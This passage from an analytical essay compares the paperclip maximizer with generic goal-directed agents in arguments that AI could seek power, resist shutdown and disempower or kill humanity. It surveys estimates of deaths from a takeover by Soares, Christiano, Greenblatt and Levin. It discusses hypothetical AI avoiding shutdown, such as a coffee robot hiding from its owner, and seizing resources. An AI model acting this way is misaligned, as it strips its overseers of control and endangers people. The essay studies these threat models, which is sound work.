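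For the generic agent, Goal Realization has the most support, since the proofs about resources and options cover many goals. Goal Pursuit also requires that nothing else the agent values outweighs gaining power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires this to hold even when gaining power means disempowering everyone.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't explain why an AI would try to disempower humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown would only explain why people couldn't simply turn off an AI that was already trying to do so. An agent that wants to save the whales can also seek power in the theorems' sense.

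An agent might even dislike seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider an aversion to power-seeking no more likely than an attraction to it. The possibility of an aversion makes individual agents harder to predict, but agents drawn at random could still tend to seek power. If developers trained their systems to avoid power-seeking and the training worked, aversion would become more likely than attraction.

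Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may be stronger than Carlsmith's argument needs. His premises are only that some deployed systems will seek power, and that the results will disempower humanity in aggregate. If a thousand AI systems each gained control of one bank, ministry or power company because it helped with their work, people could end up controlling no important institutions, even though none of the systems aimed to rule the world. One exceptional system might also be enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad's challenge still matters, because if very few kinds of agent would go that far, defenders of the argument have to explain why people are likely to build one.

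### How people would come to harm

Tarsney describes three ways in which a superhuman AI's pursuit of power could be catastrophic. Humanity's loss of power could be a catastrophe in itself, whatever the AI did next. The AI could use its power for a final goal that is terrible for people, such as turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. Or the best way for it to gain and keep power could be to kill or enslave people so that they can't threaten it later.

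A paperclip maximizer threatens people in all three ways. Because it has a use for the matter they are made of, they would be in danger even if they could not resist it.

The danger from a generic agent's final goal depends on what that goal is. Suppose an AI looking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes over the world's data centres and the power stations that supply them. It has at least partly disempowered people, but it has no use for farmland and may leave them alive. It might still kill people who tried to cut off its electricity, or whose efforts to build a competing AI looked dangerous. It could also harm people unintentionally, for example by heating rivers with waste water from its computers.

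The danger from an AI's means of gaining power depends least on its final goal, but it does depend on whether one agent gains power at another's expense. Agents that defer to each other, like the friends in Tarsney's pizza example, don't gain power at each other's expense. Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for conflict to future research.

The paperclip maximizer's conflict with people is total in the long run, but an agent with a satiable goal may conflict with them over only a few things. The coffee robot and its owner can both have electricity and the use of the kitchen, but they can't both have the final say over the off switch. Whether that conflict stays small depends on what the robot would have to do to win it. If hiding for ten minutes is enough, the owner loses very little. If the robot can prevent a shutdown only by controlling everyone who might ever press the switch, the conflict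 is very large even though the robot's goal is small.

### Whether a takeover would kill most people

*But why would the AI kill us?*, by MIRI president Nate Soares, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Most of his reasons why it would kill them apply whether or not it wants to make anything out of their bodies. For example, if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the earth would freeze. People who had just built one superintelligence might build another, and killing them could be easier than guarding against a rival indefinitely.

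Soares also answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows. Cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful to us. The horse population fell dramatically after the automobile was invented, and many of the horses left are alive because some people like them. An AI that liked people might keep people alive too, but an indifferent one would not.

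These arguments make the distinction between direct and indirect use of matter less important. An AI whose goal was to compute as many digits of pi as possible would have no direct use for the matter in a human body, but it would seek the sun's energy as much as a paperclip maximizer would.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the chance of a takeover killing billions of people is more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing people would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Sparing them would mainly delay it, perhaps by about a month, because industrializing as fast as possible would make the earth unlivable for humans. Humanity would spend a trillionth of its resources, or about $100 a year, on all sorts of things it barely cares about. Even a tiny preference for keeping people alive could therefore outweigh the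 gain from killing them, though a tiny preference for killing them could also decide the matter.

A literal paperclip maximizer can't have such a preference. If it had only the earth's mass to work with, giving up a billionth of it would mean about $6 \times 10^{18}$ fewer one-gram paperclips. It would refuse unless sparing people somehow led to more paperclips. An agent whose goals we don't know might well give up that much to spare people. This is probably the largest difference between the two agents in the argument about extinction, and it comes from the word "only" in "whose only goal", not from the word "paperclips".

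Soares said his post was only about an indifferent AI. He thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also warned that if an AI cared slightly about something like humans, it might replace us with an optimized imitation, which he counts as killing us.

Christiano lists several likely reasons for extinction, all of which he considers more likely than an AI that doesn't care at all and simply wants the resources. AI systems at war with each other might grab resources from people because a lead of a few days could decide the war. Weak systems might kill many people during a takeover because they had no gentler way to win. Others might be impatient, dislike people, or want the earth in particular as a data centre. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out wars between AI systems, because he thinks one system could more easily gain a decisive advantage.

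Ryan Greenblatt gives a fuller set of guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If AI systems acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, he expects that about half of all living people would die on average, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at 25%.

For deaths from industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive. It might care slightly, or it might expect a reward from someone else who cares, such as aliens it meets later. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough, perhaps because the AI is impatient or can't afford a delay while competing with other AI systems. This gives

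$$0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$$

or roughly a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is sufficient. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. He adds about 4% for extinction caused by an AI that actively wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. The takeover itself could also kill people. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. If humanity survives all of this, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

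$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. The 85% estimate has a large effect on the result, and one commenter put the same chance at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argued that developers who could make an AI care about people at all would probably also have prevented the takeover. This objection is serious because even if most possible agents cared slightly about people, the ones that seize power might be mostly those that don't.

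In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin argues that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail all at once, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and death rates jump. He expects 89% of people to die if an AI takes over.

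That figure seems to rely on a narrower idea of takeover than Greenblatt's. Levin gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If we exclude the last outcome and assume that half of people die in the middle one, the expected share of people killed is $(29 + 4)/37$, or 89%. So Levin appears to assume that almost every takeover kills many people, while Greenblatt's average can include takeovers in which hardly anyone dies.

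Both Greenblatt and Levin doubt that the exact number of deaths should change what people do about AI. Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if people survived. Greenblatt points out that an AI with a small motivation to spare people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

It is less clear whether milder forms of disempowerment are existential catastrophes. Thorstad cites work by Adam Bales that separates three senses of disempowerment and argues that many of them could fall well short of catastrophe. For example, people might lose control over most of the universe but keep the earth, their own governments and a comfortable life. That would be an enormous loss of potential if people could otherwise have used the universe well, but most people would care much more about whether they and their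 families survived. One commenter on Soares's post therefore argued that people shouldn't say a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone without good reason to believe it.

### Paperclips as a name for lost value

In his later essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith describes a broader meaning of "paperclips". It comes from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, so that leaving out one part could make the future nearly worthless. An AI that valued happiness but saw nothing wrong with boredom might fill the universe with a single perfect experience, repeated forever.

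Carlsmith reconstructs the general reasoning as follows. Two sets of values can agree about familiar situations because people formed them in those situations. If an agent searches a vastly larger space for the outcome that scores highest on one set, that outcome may score no better than a random one on the other. His example is classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. They have much in common in everyday life, but with complete control over the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian would leave it empty.

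In its broader sense, "paperclips" means whatever results when an agent optimizes the universe for something that isn't quite what we value. We would lose the same thing whether the result was paperclips, squiggles or tiny smiling faces.

The broader meaning of "paperclip maximizer" changes only one part of the original story, in that the agent no longer has to want a particular object. Once it has won, it still pushes its values to an extreme and controls everything. A generic goal-directed agent needn't do either, and if it wanted very little, it might leave most of the universe for others to use.

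Carlsmith doesn't fully accept the fragility argument. People's values also differ slightly, so without some limit the argument implies that most humans would be paperclip maximizers relative to one another. You might even be one relative to yourself after reading a book that changed your values a little. He thinks plenty of humans would create something far better than paperclips, which suggests that value is less fragile than the argument implies, at least for the differences between people.

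He concludes that much of the danger comes from giving any agent complete and permanent control. People with different values can live together partly because none of them has that much power. But a balance of power among AI systems wouldn't protect people if none of the systems cared about them. For example, staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers might make deals with each other but not with humanity.

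A commenter on the essay objected that adding agents with different values to the world isn't always bad for those already there. Population growth does this too, and the commenter doubted that a person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The comparison is fair for AI systems that trade with people and take part in their institutions, but not for systems that could take what they wanted without trading.

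### Strength and scope

The table compares the two agents on each of Carlsmith's premises.

| Premise | Paperclip maximizer | Generic goal-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| People can build it | Needs one unlimited goal and no competing values | Many designs would count |
| People have incentives to deploy it | None, if they know its goal | Strong, because many jobs require planning |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Unsafe by definition, but it must hide its goal to look attractive | Depends on what training produces |
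| It seeks power in harmful ways | Yes, once it is capable enough | Depends on its limits, its other values and how it chooses |
| This disempowers humanity | Its goal gives it no reason to stop, so the outcome depends on its ability | Also depends on how much it wants and whether people are in the way |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | Almost certainly | Depends on what it does with its power and what it leaves to people |

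The paperclip maximizer makes the last three premises easy to defend and the first two much harder. A multiplication shows how this affects the overall risk:

$$\text{risk from an agent} = P(\text{deployed}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{deployed})$$

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that people deploy a powerful literal paperclip maximizer, and a 50% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The risk is 0.0001 × 0.5, or 0.005%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that people deploy powerful goal-directed agents, and a 5% chance that these then cause a catastrophe. The risk is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%, which is 800 times as high. The 4% includes the risk from a paperclip maximizer, since it is one kind of goal-directed agent.

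On these assumptions, the overall chance of catastrophe is 4%, and ruling out paperclip maximizers lowers it by only 0.005 percentage points. The fact that nobody would build a paperclip maximizer is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the whole argument. Someone who finds the paperclip story convincing may instead overestimate the risk tenfold, at 40%, by multiplying the 80% chance of deploying some goal-directed agent by the paperclip maximizer's 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

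The 5% for goal-directed agents could be the product of two probabilities: a 10% chance that the agents people deploy include one that seeks unlimited resources and gives people almost no weight, and a 50% chance that such an agent causes a catastrophe. This assumes that other agents never cause one. If evidence about training cut the 10% to 1%, the total risk would fall from 4% to 0.4%, whereas learning that nobody will ever build a paperclip maximizer would barely change it.

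### How far the general argument reaches

Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument covers nearly any superhuman AI that people could build soon, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares limits the claim to AI built with "anything remotely like modern methods" and anything like today's understanding of AI. Because their claim is about how people build AI, they can accept that a safe goal-directed agent is possible while holding that nobody yet knows how to build one.

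In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky argues that a system with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, which pushes it to correct those beliefs. He argues that nothing comparable pushes a system towards a better goal if its current one works well in training but is terrible elsewhere. This would explain why greater intelligence doesn't bring better values, but it doesn't show how far from human values training leaves a system to begin with.

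In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he thinks an imagined "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. But he rejects the argument that training on many tasks inevitably teaches AI systems to seek power. He says this reasoning is a vague conceptual argument, not proof, and that it assumes a system focused obsessively on one narrow goal. According to Anthropic's research, he writes, models are psychologically much more complex than that, with many humanlike motivations that they pick up from human writing.

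Amodei does accept a more moderate argument. AI systems develop strange behaviors for many reasons. Some of these behaviors will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. He considers misalignment a real risk, though he doesn't think that it is inevitable or that one can show it to be probable from first principles.

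This version of the argument doesn't require that most goals lead to catastrophe, and in most of his examples the AI doesn't start out wanting power. Instrumental convergence still matters later, since an AI that had decided to exterminate humanity would then have reasons to seek power.

Amodei's objection about a single narrow goal is strong against the literal paperclip maximizer but weaker against Soares's view. In another passage Carlsmith quotes, Soares predicts that the first artificial minds will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. He expects trouble when such a mind starts to resolve its inner conflicts, because small details could determine what it ends up wanting. Carlsmith replies that human minds are messy too, and that people also change their values when they reflect on them.

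A commenter on Soares's post drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same messiness. An AI whose values came from human culture might respect the boundaries of people who already exist, even if it wasn't especially fond of them. If it later built a more single-minded successor, it would have a reason to make the successor respect those boundaries too. Amodei himself expects systems to stay coherent for longer as they get more capable, since long tasks require it. The main disagreement is therefore about which of its early values a system would still have once it became more coherent.
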